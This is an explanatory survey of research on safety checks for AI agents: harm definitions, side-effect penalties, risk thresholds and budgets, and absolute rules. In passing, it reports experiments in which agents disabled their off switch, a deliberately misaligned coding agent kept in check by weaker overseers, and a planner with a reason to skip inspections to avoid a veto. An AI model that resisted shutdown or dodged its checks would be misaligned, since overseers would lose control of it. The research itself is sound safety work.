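R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that fit the training data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one in a million of these predictors were dangerous and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are both small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards such errors, but they have not measured either number.

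The theorem addresses hidden goals in the predictor, but does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also does not show whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given hazard. The agent with the unfamiliar archive would therefore still have the same problem if it had too little evidence for theory C. The paper sets requirements for labelling the training data but does not provide a finished labelling method.

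In July 2026, LawZero had about 40 employees and had not decided what its final product would be, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. In September, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing facilities in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (BetaKit, 2026). In early December, LawZero still described Scientist AI on its website as in development. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

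## Defining harm and side effects

Even if the world model predicted every outcome correctly, the check would need a specification of which outcomes are violations, and a word like "harm" is too vague for a machine to apply.

### Rules about what to leave alone

Weld and Etzioni gave their software agent two kinds of rule. The agent must obey a "dont-disturb" rule at every step, even if that means failing its goal. It has to satisfy a "restore" rule only at the end of the task, and only if the rule doesn't conflict with the goal.

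For the agent that has to bring disk use below 90%, this rule protects the documents:

dont-disturb( written-to-tape(f) or is-a-file(f) )

Here f stands for any file. After each action, the file must still exist, have a copy on tape, or both. In general, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if everything that met condition C at the start still meets it after each action.

The rule forbids only new damage. Suppose the condition is that no one else can read a user's files. If others can already read one of them, the agent may leave it that way. Rules of this kind never contradict each other, because an agent can satisfy them all by changing nothing.

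The planner looks for harm while it builds the plan. Before adding an action, it compares each effect of the action with each rule and works out when the effect would break the rule. Deleting the file paper.tex makes "is a file" false, so it breaks the rule unless paper.tex has a copy on tape. The planner then has four options:

- Disavow the threat, if the effect was already true at the start and the action changes nothing.
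- Confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false.
- Evade it by making the other half of the rule true, in this case by copying paper.tex to tape first.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to free space.

Since paper.tex exists at the start and the command always deletes it, the agent must either evade or refuse. Each comparison is fast because its running time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the rule.

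A restore rule makes the agent try to undo certain changes after reaching its goal. For example, an agent may have to uncompress files to search old mail, and restore(compressed(f)) makes it compress them again afterwards. The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal, then adds clean-up steps and abandons any that it cannot achieve. Because it ignores clean-up when choosing how to reach the goal, it can choose a plan that leaves permanent changes even when another plan would have avoided them. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, partly because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

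The designers have to write down all the rules, the complete starting situation and every effect of every action. For example, the description of moving a block off another block must state that the lower block is now clear, which a person would take for granted. The rules also treat harm as all or nothing. Making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, and Weld and Etzioni could only suggest a further rule against using more than necessary. Applying that rule might require the agent to examine every possible plan to find the one that uses the least.

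Both kinds of rule compare the world with its state when the user gave the order. This works only if nothing except the agent changes the world. If a colleague deletes a file while the agent is working, the agent's plan no longer satisfies the definition, even though the agent did nothing wrong. To separate the agent's effects from other changes, the check has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the agent's actions.

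### What would have happened otherwise

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing an action with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(outcome of the default) − U(outcome of the action))

U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The formula compares the two outcomes for the same person in the same circumstances and counts only the cases in which the default would have been better.

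Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Two treatments lead to the same survival rate:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Doctors prefer treatment 1, but a check based only on survival rates would rate the two as equal. To tell them apart, the world model has to predict what would have happened to the same patient under the default. Outcome data alone cannot determine that outcome, because nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated.

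Richens and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, an agent that scores actions only by their outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions after certain changes in its environment, even if it can retrain. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is below that level and the action caused this outcome rather than a better one. The test for causation can hold some facts fixed while changing the action. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so comparing the outcomes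 with and without the heart attack shows no harm. But if we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

The two definitions give different results in a case that Richens and colleagues constructed. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to help if he can. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and a second will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier.

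Richens and colleagues compare the officer's decision with a rescue attempt. The soldier would have died either way, so by their definition the officer did no harm. Beckers and colleagues' test allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. A rescue attempt would then have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision harmed him. The first answer seems more useful for a check that has to choose an action, because neither choice would save the soldier.

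But under the simple comparison, an AI could also rob a man whom somebody else was about to rob. For such cases, Richens and colleagues have a second version of their formula, which leaves out how the AI's robbery affects the other thief. The designer then has to choose which effects to leave out, and Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the designer too much freedom to tailor the result.

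Their own method may have to try many combinations of actions and fixed facts, which is a practical drawback. They expect models of harm to be small enough to make this manageable, but Richens and colleagues point out that even the drug model in their own paper is too large, since it has a continuous range of doses. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends the definition to amounts of harm. According to Richens and colleagues, it finds that treatment 1 is harmful too, because some of the patients who die would have survived with treatment 2.

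### Three baselines

A doctor can compare a treatment with a placebo or with standard care, but a general-purpose agent needs a baseline for every task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses small grid worlds to show how the obvious baselines fail. The agents lose points for any difference between the actual state of the world and the baseline.

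One possible baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state. In a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while an agent crosses the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent trying to preserve it takes the dish off the belt. A check with this baseline would veto every action that let the customer eat, including doing nothing. On a shared server, an agent under this check would try to stop colleagues from editing their own files.

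Another choice is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a side effect. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to undo that side effect.

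*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Rescuing the vase counts as an effect once, when it happens, and leaving it alone afterwards adds no penalty. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Simulating several more steps of doing nothing after both the action and its alternative fixes this, because the vase breaks in only one of the simulations.

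The remedy can cause false vetoes. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the agent then did nothing, wind would blow in and knock over a vase, so opening the door gets the full penalty even if the agent is about to close it. A check with this baseline might never let the agent leave the house. The probabilistic shields make the opposite error, because they would assume the agent will close the door.

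Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car does not count as a side effect. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but that works only for driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a more general baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. This baseline assumes that the human would cope, rather than that inaction is safe.

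### Limiting impact without naming harms

Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. hoped to spare designers from listing every possible harm, so their measures penalise an agent for any change to what is possible afterwards.

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

penalty = (1 / number of states) × sum over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s))

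In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s and 0 if it cannot. Other versions also depend on how long it takes. Suppose a folder holds three files with no backups. Each file can be present or gone, so there are eight states. The table compares relative reachability with a cruder measure based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline.

| Files deleted | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Cruder penalty |
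|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |

Under the cruder measure, an agent that has deleted one file has no reason to spare the other two. Relative reachability penalizes each further deletion, although the penalty for the first file is larger than for the other two combined. Relative reachability also treats a worthless temporary file and the only copy of a customer's records alike, because it counts states regardless of their value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback.

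Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra goals that it does not pursue. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

score(a) = reward(a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(nothing))

Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could still achieve on extra goal i after action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here is an invented case with three extra goals and λ = 0.5:

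| Action | Reward | Achievable on the three goals | Relative change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a shortcut and break a vase | 1 | 8, 1, 5 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Take a detour | 0.9 | 8, 6, 5 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Take the shortcut and disable the off switch | 1 | 12, 9, 9 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.75 |

The agent takes the detour even if none of its goals mentions vases. If λ were below 0.4, it would break the vase. The formula penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal.

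The off switch also shows how a delayed effect can go almost unpenalized. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, worth one point per step, with each later point worth 0.4% less than the one before. An agent that disables the switch now can collect 250 points. An agent that does nothing now can still collect 249, because it could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is based on a difference of 1 point instead of 250. Simulating several steps of doing nothing after each choice fixes this, because the agent is still on if it disabled the switch and off if it didn't.

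Krakovna and colleagues tested all combinations of baseline and measure. On their scale, 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour. These are the results for relative reachability when it counts how long it takes to reach each state:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state | 0 | Good | Near 1 |
| Nothing from the start | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
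| Nothing from now on | Near 1 | Good | Near 1 |

In the box world, the shortest path to the goal permanently traps a box in a corner, and the penalty prevented this with every baseline. In the other two worlds, an agent with no penalty did well, but adding a penalty with the wrong baseline caused the bad behaviour.

Turner and colleagues generated their extra goals at random and found that as few as five could prevent side effects. But in the off-switch world, the version that did not simulate ahead disabled the switch.

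These experiments tested the principle in tiny worlds with known rules. The exact version of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible for a folder of 1,000 files. Later work applied attainable utility preservation to more complex environments, but Lindner and colleagues identify a problem that more computing power does not solve. In the real world, even walking across a room changes the weather slightly, so a measure that counts every change would penalise almost anything an agent does. Better predictions make this worse because the agent foresees more changes. To penalise causing a hurricane but not a shower, the measure needs some definition of which changes are bad, but impact measures were meant to avoid the need to specify that.

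*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) offers a partial solution by penalising only changes for the worse, again compared with doing nothing from now on. But penalising only losses can remove an agent's reason to accept being switched off. In Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test, when the baseline was doing nothing from the start, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change did not.

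Researchers have since applied these ideas to language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) links relative reachability to methods that use the order in which things normally happen to learn which actions are irreversible. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone. The system raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one, so the long-run rate of bad outcomes approaches a chosen target.

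In Overman and Bayati's tests, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned coding agent in check. In text-based games that record ethical violations, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. But someone still has to list which outcomes count as bad and notice when one occurs. Learning from bad outcomes also suits frequent, minor harms better than a single irreversible one.

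*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) uses a penalty that specifies who is harmed. Language-model agents received requests for favours, some of which could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the risky ones from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%). Feedback about errors caused by earlier favours seemed to help agents find safer ways to keep helping.

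All these measures are penalties, but a check could instead veto any action whose impact exceeds a limit. Krakovna and colleagues consider hard constraints too inflexible for a general measure of side effects, because a ban on irreversible changes would also forbid making an omelette.

### Borrowing the rules from human rights law

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose taking the list of harms from law. They would bind AI systems only to negative rights, which protect people from interference, as the rights to life and property do. They leave out positive rights, which entitle people to something, such as education, because they see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or pensions.

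One proposal avoids defining each right in a formula by treating an action as compliant with human rights if a particular system of courts would judge that it is. A court asks which rights are relevant, whether the action interferes with them, and whether the law justifies the interference. The AI system would learn to predict the verdict and rule out plans with more than a very small risk of a violation. Real courts would handle only a small minority of cases.

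They argue in part that the world already largely agrees on these rights. Practically every country protects life, physical integrity and property to some extent, and governments can agree on the protections without agreeing on the philosophy behind them. They also expect general rights to cover new situations better than a long list of specific prohibitions. The law also provides examples to learn from, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

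The proposal is a framework, not a working system. Past human rights cases mostly concern people and governments, and may cover little of what an AI system could do. Court documents describe events in words, so the AI system's plans would need translating into a form that a predictor of verdicts can assess. The documents can also be biased, since a court may describe the facts in a way that supports its decision. Bajgar and Horenovsky tried asking the language model GPT-3 whether described actions violated human rights. GPT-3 showed some ability to do this, but they did not consider it reliable.

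Most rights also have exceptions. When free speech conflicts with privacy, a court weighs the two in the circumstances of the case, and nobody can say in advance which will take priority. The rule that the check applies is therefore only a prediction of how a court would decide. For example, it is unclear whether PocketOS's 30-hour outage violated anyone's right to property, and without data from a similar case, that prediction would have been a guess.

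Rules based on rights would miss some harms even if every forecast were perfect. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that mildly offensive behaviour does not violate rights, and that competition and financial stability need separate protection. They exclude military uses, and would add rights for animals or digital minds only once enough people agreed on them.

### Harm by doing nothing

Unlike Asimov's First Law, negative rights include no general duty to help. If the harm an AI does is measured against what would happen if it did nothing, then doing nothing can never count as harm.

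Richens and colleagues judge whether an omission is harmful by comparing it with a default action. If Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, she has not harmed him, because by default she would keep them. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. A doctor who fails to treat a patient can harm him, while a passer-by with no duty of care only fails to benefit him. The formula is the same in each case, but choosing the default requires a moral judgement about who owes what to whom.

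Weld and Etzioni considered extending their rules to other people's actions, so that an agent would also try to stop a named user, or everyone, from breaking a dont-disturb rule. They noted that the agent would not know what others were trying to do, so it might tidy away work in progress. People would probably find its interventions extremely annoying. It might also neglect its own tasks and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

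A duty to act also makes checking harder. Normally, if the check vetoes an action, the AI can safely do nothing. But if doing nothing can also break a rule, the check must predict the consequences of that too, and every option may turn out to break a rule.

### Who decides contested cases

Both definitions of harm depend on a default that someone has to choose. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it shows where people disagree. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, because the waiter is worse off than he can normally expect to be, but not in countries where waiters don't expect tips. They suggest that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may likewise be using different defaults.

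Sometimes the parties disagree about the alternatives. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car on a highway eight seconds before a collision. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. The manufacturer says the car was right to choose the lesser harm. Bob says it should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt.

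The formal definition does not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which actions the model includes. If the model contains only "do nothing" and "hit the fence", the manufacturer is right. If it also contains "alert the driver", and Bob is as good a driver as he believes, then Bob is right. Under Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, a court would have the final say, but it might not hear the case until long after the crash. The car has only eight seconds to act, so whoever lists its options settles the question in advance.

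## Rules that allow some risk and rules that conflict

A rule such as "never kill" doesn't include a probability, but a world model's predictions are probabilities, so someone has to decide how likely a death must be before the rule applies. Philosophers who study absolute moral rules, which no amount of good can outweigh, have the same problem.

### Three ways to apply an absolute rule

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways to apply a rule when outcomes are uncertain, each with a drawback. Zero tolerance forbids any action that might break the rule, which rules out nearly everything. Driving a friend to the airport could kill a pedestrian, and almost any action could break a forgotten promise. A second option is to forbid only actions that are certain to break the rule, but then the rule almost never applies. The third is to forbid actions whose probability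 of breaking the rule is above some threshold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the objection that thresholds are arbitrary, since it is unclear what could justify a limit of 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold of 50% from an example. You may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather watch a game. Assume that keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If the probability that you promised is p, painting has a chance p of turning out better than watching the game guilt-free, and watching the game has a chance 1 − p of being guilt-free. Once p reaches 50%, painting is at least as likely as watching the game to reach any given level of goodness, so you should paint.

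Tarsney concedes that 50% seems far too lax for serious rules, since a judge should not sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. The argument sets only an upper limit, so the designer of a check still has to choose a lower threshold.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a harder objection. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. Your rule lets you shoot a deliberate killer but never someone who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the rule forbids an action when the chance of killing someone unaware is above 10%, and each skier independently has a probability p = 9% of being unaware. The rule then allows each shot when judged separately. But the chance that at least one skier is unaware is 2p − p², or 17.2%, so the rule forbids the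 two shots when judged together. It would also forbid killing both skiers with one bullet, while allowing you to kill them with two bullets if each shot is judged separately.

### How small risks add up

The same arithmetic applies to any agent that takes many actions. Under a 1% threshold, a check allows every action with a 0.9% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation after n actions is 1 − 0.991ⁿ:

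| Actions at 0.9% each | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8.6% |
| 70 | 46.9% |
| 250 | 89.6% |

Real risks are rarely independent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 180 test scenarios in which an attacker tried to mislead a language-model agent, first with at most four turns and then with at most ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every turn had carried the same independent risk, it would have risen to about 76%. Some runs ended before the limit, and some scenarios may be safe however long they last, which could help explain the smaller rise. In scenarios designed to test instability over long tasks, the share rose more, from 62.9% to 80.0%.

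*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses the data an agent has seen, the tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible to calculate the chance that it will ever reach a violation. In its experiments, every unsupervised agent eventually reached one. An agent with any constant risk above zero will also reach one if it runs for long enough.

### A risk budget for the whole task

One fix is to set a limit on the total risk of a task and divide that limit among the steps, as RECREG does. This works even if the risks are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* uses this fact, called Boole's inequality, to divide a total risk limit among separate constraints.

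Dividing the limit equally among actions causes false vetoes. If a task with a 1% limit has one action with a risk of 0.8% and four with a risk of 0.01% each, the total is 0.84%, which is within the limit. But each action's equal share is 0.2%, so the check would veto the riskiest one. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) lets the shares vary. For example, a passenger in a small automated aircraft can ask to reach a town within 30 minutes with at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner chooses the route and the division of risk together, so it can use more of the limit where flying close to an obstacle saves the most time. A limit of zero would usually be impossible to meet, because a strong enough gust could push the aircraft off any course.

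This method checks the plan as a whole, so it needs the whole plan in advance, but a language-model agent usually decides what to do as it goes along. The method also needs a model simple enough to optimise, and Ono and colleagues assume linear motion and errors that follow a bell curve.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore deducts risk from a shared budget during the task. Fixed rules and a language model give each step a risk score. Before accepting a step, the system samples several possible outcomes and gives the worst ones extra weight. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and rolls it back. The weighting matters because an average hides rare disasters. If 95 of 100 sampled outcomes score 0 and five score 10, the average is 0.5, but the average of the worst ten is 5.

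With the model Llama3-70B, the system cut the success rate of attacks in the user's prompt from 87.75% to 43.5%, and of attacks hidden in other data from 45.5% to 13.95%. The agent's performance without attacks rose slightly. These figures are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the shared budget. The budget is measured in severity points, so it doesn't limit the probability of a violation.

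### Where a plan begins and ends

Under a risk budget, what an agent may do next depends on how much risk it has already taken. An agent that has used 0.9% of a 1% budget can't take an action with a 0.2% risk, although the check would allow an agent that has used none of its budget to take it. Huemer gives the example of criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the acceptable risk, over millions of trials they will almost certainly exceed the limit for the whole series.

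It is also unclear whose actions should count. If every jury's convictions count, the standard of proof rises with each trial. If only a jury's own convictions count, one jury may convict at 95% certainty while another that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence needs 99%.

A company can run many copies of an AI agent, so it matters whether each copy has its own risk budget or all of them share one. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% budget, the chance that at least one of them breaks the rule is 99.996%. A shared 1% budget would leave each agent 0.001%. The length of the budget period matters as much. If the budget renews with every task, splitting a job into two tasks doubles the allowed risk. A budget that never renews eventually runs out, and the agent has to stop working.

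Tarsney avoids budgets by judging each choice separately, where a choice is anything the agent can control independently. Shooting two skiers then counts as two choices, even with one bullet. But if the only possible shot hits both, it becomes a single choice with a 17.2% risk, and the rule forbids it. Tarsney accepts this odd result as a drawback. A larger drawback for a check is that nothing limits the total risk, so the agent with 70 actions still has a 47% chance of a violation.

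Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, sets the threshold separately for each potential victim. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war in three ways, under a threshold of 10%:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Innocent people killed | Per-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot one man who may be innocent | 10.1% | 10.1% chance of one | Forbid |
| Bomb a building with 500 people | 10% | 10% chance of 500 | Allow |
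| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random | 10% | One million for certain | Allow |

A check with a per-person threshold of 1% would likewise let an agent erase the records of one customer chosen at random from 200.

Another option is to use penalties again but cap the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theory in which saving lives is worth at most 100 points in total and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Saving lives can then justify up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person, but never a certain killing. If a designer caps the value of a whole task at 100 points and deducts 10,000 per violation, no plan with more than a 1% risk of a violation can score better than a plan with no benefit and no risk. This limits accumulated risk without a separate budget, and very large backups could no longer outweigh the rule. But the designer must put every benefit on one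 scale. An agent close to the cap would also refuse almost any risk, because it has little left to gain.

### When every option breaks a rule

Suppose an agent looks after a customer database on a failing disk. Its rules, in order of importance, forbid permanent loss of customer data, disclosure of the data to outsiders, and outages of more than an hour. The threshold for each is 1%.

| Option | Permanent loss | Disclosure | Long outage |
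|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Shut down and copy the data to the company's spare disk | 2.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Keep running and copy the data to a public server | 1.9% | 100% | 1.9% |

The check vetoes all three options. If its fallback is to do nothing, the AI ends up with the option most likely to destroy the data. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, makes the same point with the example of an AI that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction. A threshold forbids both outcomes and gives no reason to prefer the thousand deaths to extinction.

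**Strict ranking** compares the options on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. An AI using it chooses the public server because the risk of loss is 1.9%, compared with 2.0% for the spare disk. This exposes every customer's data to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this kind of ranking "implausibly fanatical". Strict ranking is also unstable. A new estimate of 1.8% for the spare disk would reverse the choice, much as small changes in position made the Bristol robot waver between two people.

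**Minimising violations** works better if the check weights each violation by how serious it is. The expected number of broken rules is 1.20 for doing nothing, 1.02 for the spare disk and 1.04 for the public server. The last two are almost equal because a simple count treats a disclosure the same as a long outage. If a loss counts for 100 points, a disclosure for 50 and a long outage for 5, the totals are 63, 7 and 52, so the spare disk is best. The result depends on the weights, and if a disclosure counted for only 4 points, the public server would be best.

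**Handing the decision to a person** takes time, and the disk may fail in the meantime. If the 60% is the risk over the next hour at a steady rate, waiting five minutes carries a 7% risk of losing the data and waiting twenty minutes carries a 26% risk, both above the threshold. The person also still needs some way to compare a leak with an outage.

A holding action would help by giving a person time to respond. If pausing the database stopped the disk from wearing out, the agent could pause it at once, and a person would have up to an hour to answer before the pause broke the outage rule. If nobody answered, the agent could use the weights to decide. Lin and colleagues include a "hold" verdict in DreamGuard, alongside "pass" and "block", for cases where confidence is low or risk has built up. A "hold" stops the action and triggers a cautious response, which need not involve a person.

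### Barrington's case for absolute rules

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) gives four arguments that absolute rules would make advanced AI safer even if no absolute moral theory is true. One of its proposed designs has a "maximizer" that can act only through a "vetoer", the same division as between the planner and the check.

The main argument for a veto is that a plan to do something terrible is evidence of a fault in the AI. If an AI wants to kill millions of people, either its designers would want this too or its goals are wrong. Suppose the prior probability is one in a billion that the designers would want it and one in 1,000 that the AI's goals are wrong. Once the AI proposes the killing, wrong goals are a million times more likely to be the explanation. A veto is therefore almost certain to be right, whatever benefits the AI predicts.

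The argument is weaker for everyday rules. An agent that proposes a two-hour outage may well have a good reason, so the proposal is weak evidence that its goals are wrong.

Barrington's second reason concerns an AI whose goals are exactly what its designers specified. Future technology might create beings that turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than humans do, and an AI that maximises happiness would then replace us. Training it to believe that humans are worth more would be fragile, because evidence could overturn the belief, or the AI could draw other bad conclusions from it. A rule against killing would protect humans without requiring the AI to hold a false belief. The third reason is that there are some actions an AI that learns by trial and error must never try, even once. The fourth is that a duty not to interfere with the off switch works even if the AI would prefer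 to stay on. Designs without such a duty have to make the AI exactly indifferent to being switched off, which is very hard.

Barrington multiplies the seriousness of a violation by its probability and rounds the result. The AI compares actions by this number first, and considers ordinary benefits and drawbacks only to break ties. If it rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.02, a 0.9% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so benefits can justify it. A 0.9% risk of killing 1,000 people means nine expected deaths, so the rule still applies. A rule that ignored every risk below 1% would allow both.

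Rounding also helps with the failing disk. Both ways of copying the data have a 2% risk of loss when rounded to the nearest percentage point, so the agent chooses based on the harm of the leak and uses the spare disk. But risks of 1.4% and 1.6% would round to different numbers, and the agent would again accept a leak for a slightly lower risk of loss. Barrington defends such cut-offs because a rule that always gave way to benefits would no longer be absolute.

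To handle accumulated risk, Barrington suggests in a footnote that the rounding could become finer after the agent has taken some risk. This is in effect a risk budget, so it also needs a starting point and a way to decide whose actions count.

Barrington admits that such an agent can look inconsistent. Ronnie aims a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. If the first chamber is the loaded one, firing kills her, but holding fire lets many others die. If it is any other chamber, firing only frightens her. If Ronnie knew which chamber was loaded, he would hold fire in either case. But he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing counts as zero, so he should fire to protect the others. Barrington replies that this is irrational only if outcomes are all that matter. A threshold also has a practical drawback for a check, because it can reward ignorance. An agent that inspects an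 archive before moving files to it might find a fault and have its plan vetoed, so the planner has a reason to skip the inspection.

### D'Alessandro's case against relying on them

D'Alessandro's main target is an AI that takes its values from deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties. Many of these theories treat causing harm as much worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. The argument runs as follows:

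1. Causing harm is wrong unless the benefits are far greater.
2. Creating a person causes all the pain and pleasure in that person's life.
3. In a typical life, the pleasure is not far greater than the pain.
4. Creating people is therefore wrong, and so is helping others to do it.
5. An AI that expects people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings may try to stop them now, by persuasion, sterilisation or killing, to avoid worse violations of its own later.

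A related argument leads to paralysis. Everyday actions slightly shift the timing of conceptions, which changes who is born. An agent that counts every later harm in those lives as its own doing should do as little as possible.

The fifth step holds only if the AI tries to minimise its violations over time. A veto applies only to the proposed action and doesn't give the planner a goal of preventing future violations. A rule against killing would also veto the most extreme of these measures. The paralysis argument is more relevant to a check, because a rule against causing any harm, however far in the future, would forbid nearly everything.

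D'Alessandro also considers adding strict safety rules on top of a moral theory, and raises two problems. Absolute rules are hard to apply to risks, and the theory may require what the safety rules forbid, which leaves it unclear what the AI should do. This conflict is less serious for a check whose rules only forbid things, because the planner can obey them by giving up its goal. It returns if the rules also include duties to act, such as Asimov's ban on letting people come to harm.

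D'Alessandro concludes that absolute prohibitions offer no easy way to make an arbitrary moral theory safe, but allows that a future account might solve the problem of risk. This is compatible with Barrington's claim that such prohibitions would help. The exact threshold hardly matters for a rule against mass killing, because a deliberate plan to kill millions would exceed the limit whether it was set at 1% or one in a million. But ordinary actions can carry a 0.2% or 2% risk of losing customer data, so whether a rule against such losses allows them depends on the threshold, budget and weights someone has chosen.

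## Plans that the rules fail to forbid

Thresholds, budgets and weights apply only to harms that someone has written a rule about. A harmful plan that breaks no written rule passes the check at any threshold, even if the world model predicts every consequence correctly. These gaps are more serious because a planner searches for whatever serves its goal best, and a harmful plan that nobody thought to forbid may be quicker or use fewer resources than an acceptable one.

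### The burning building

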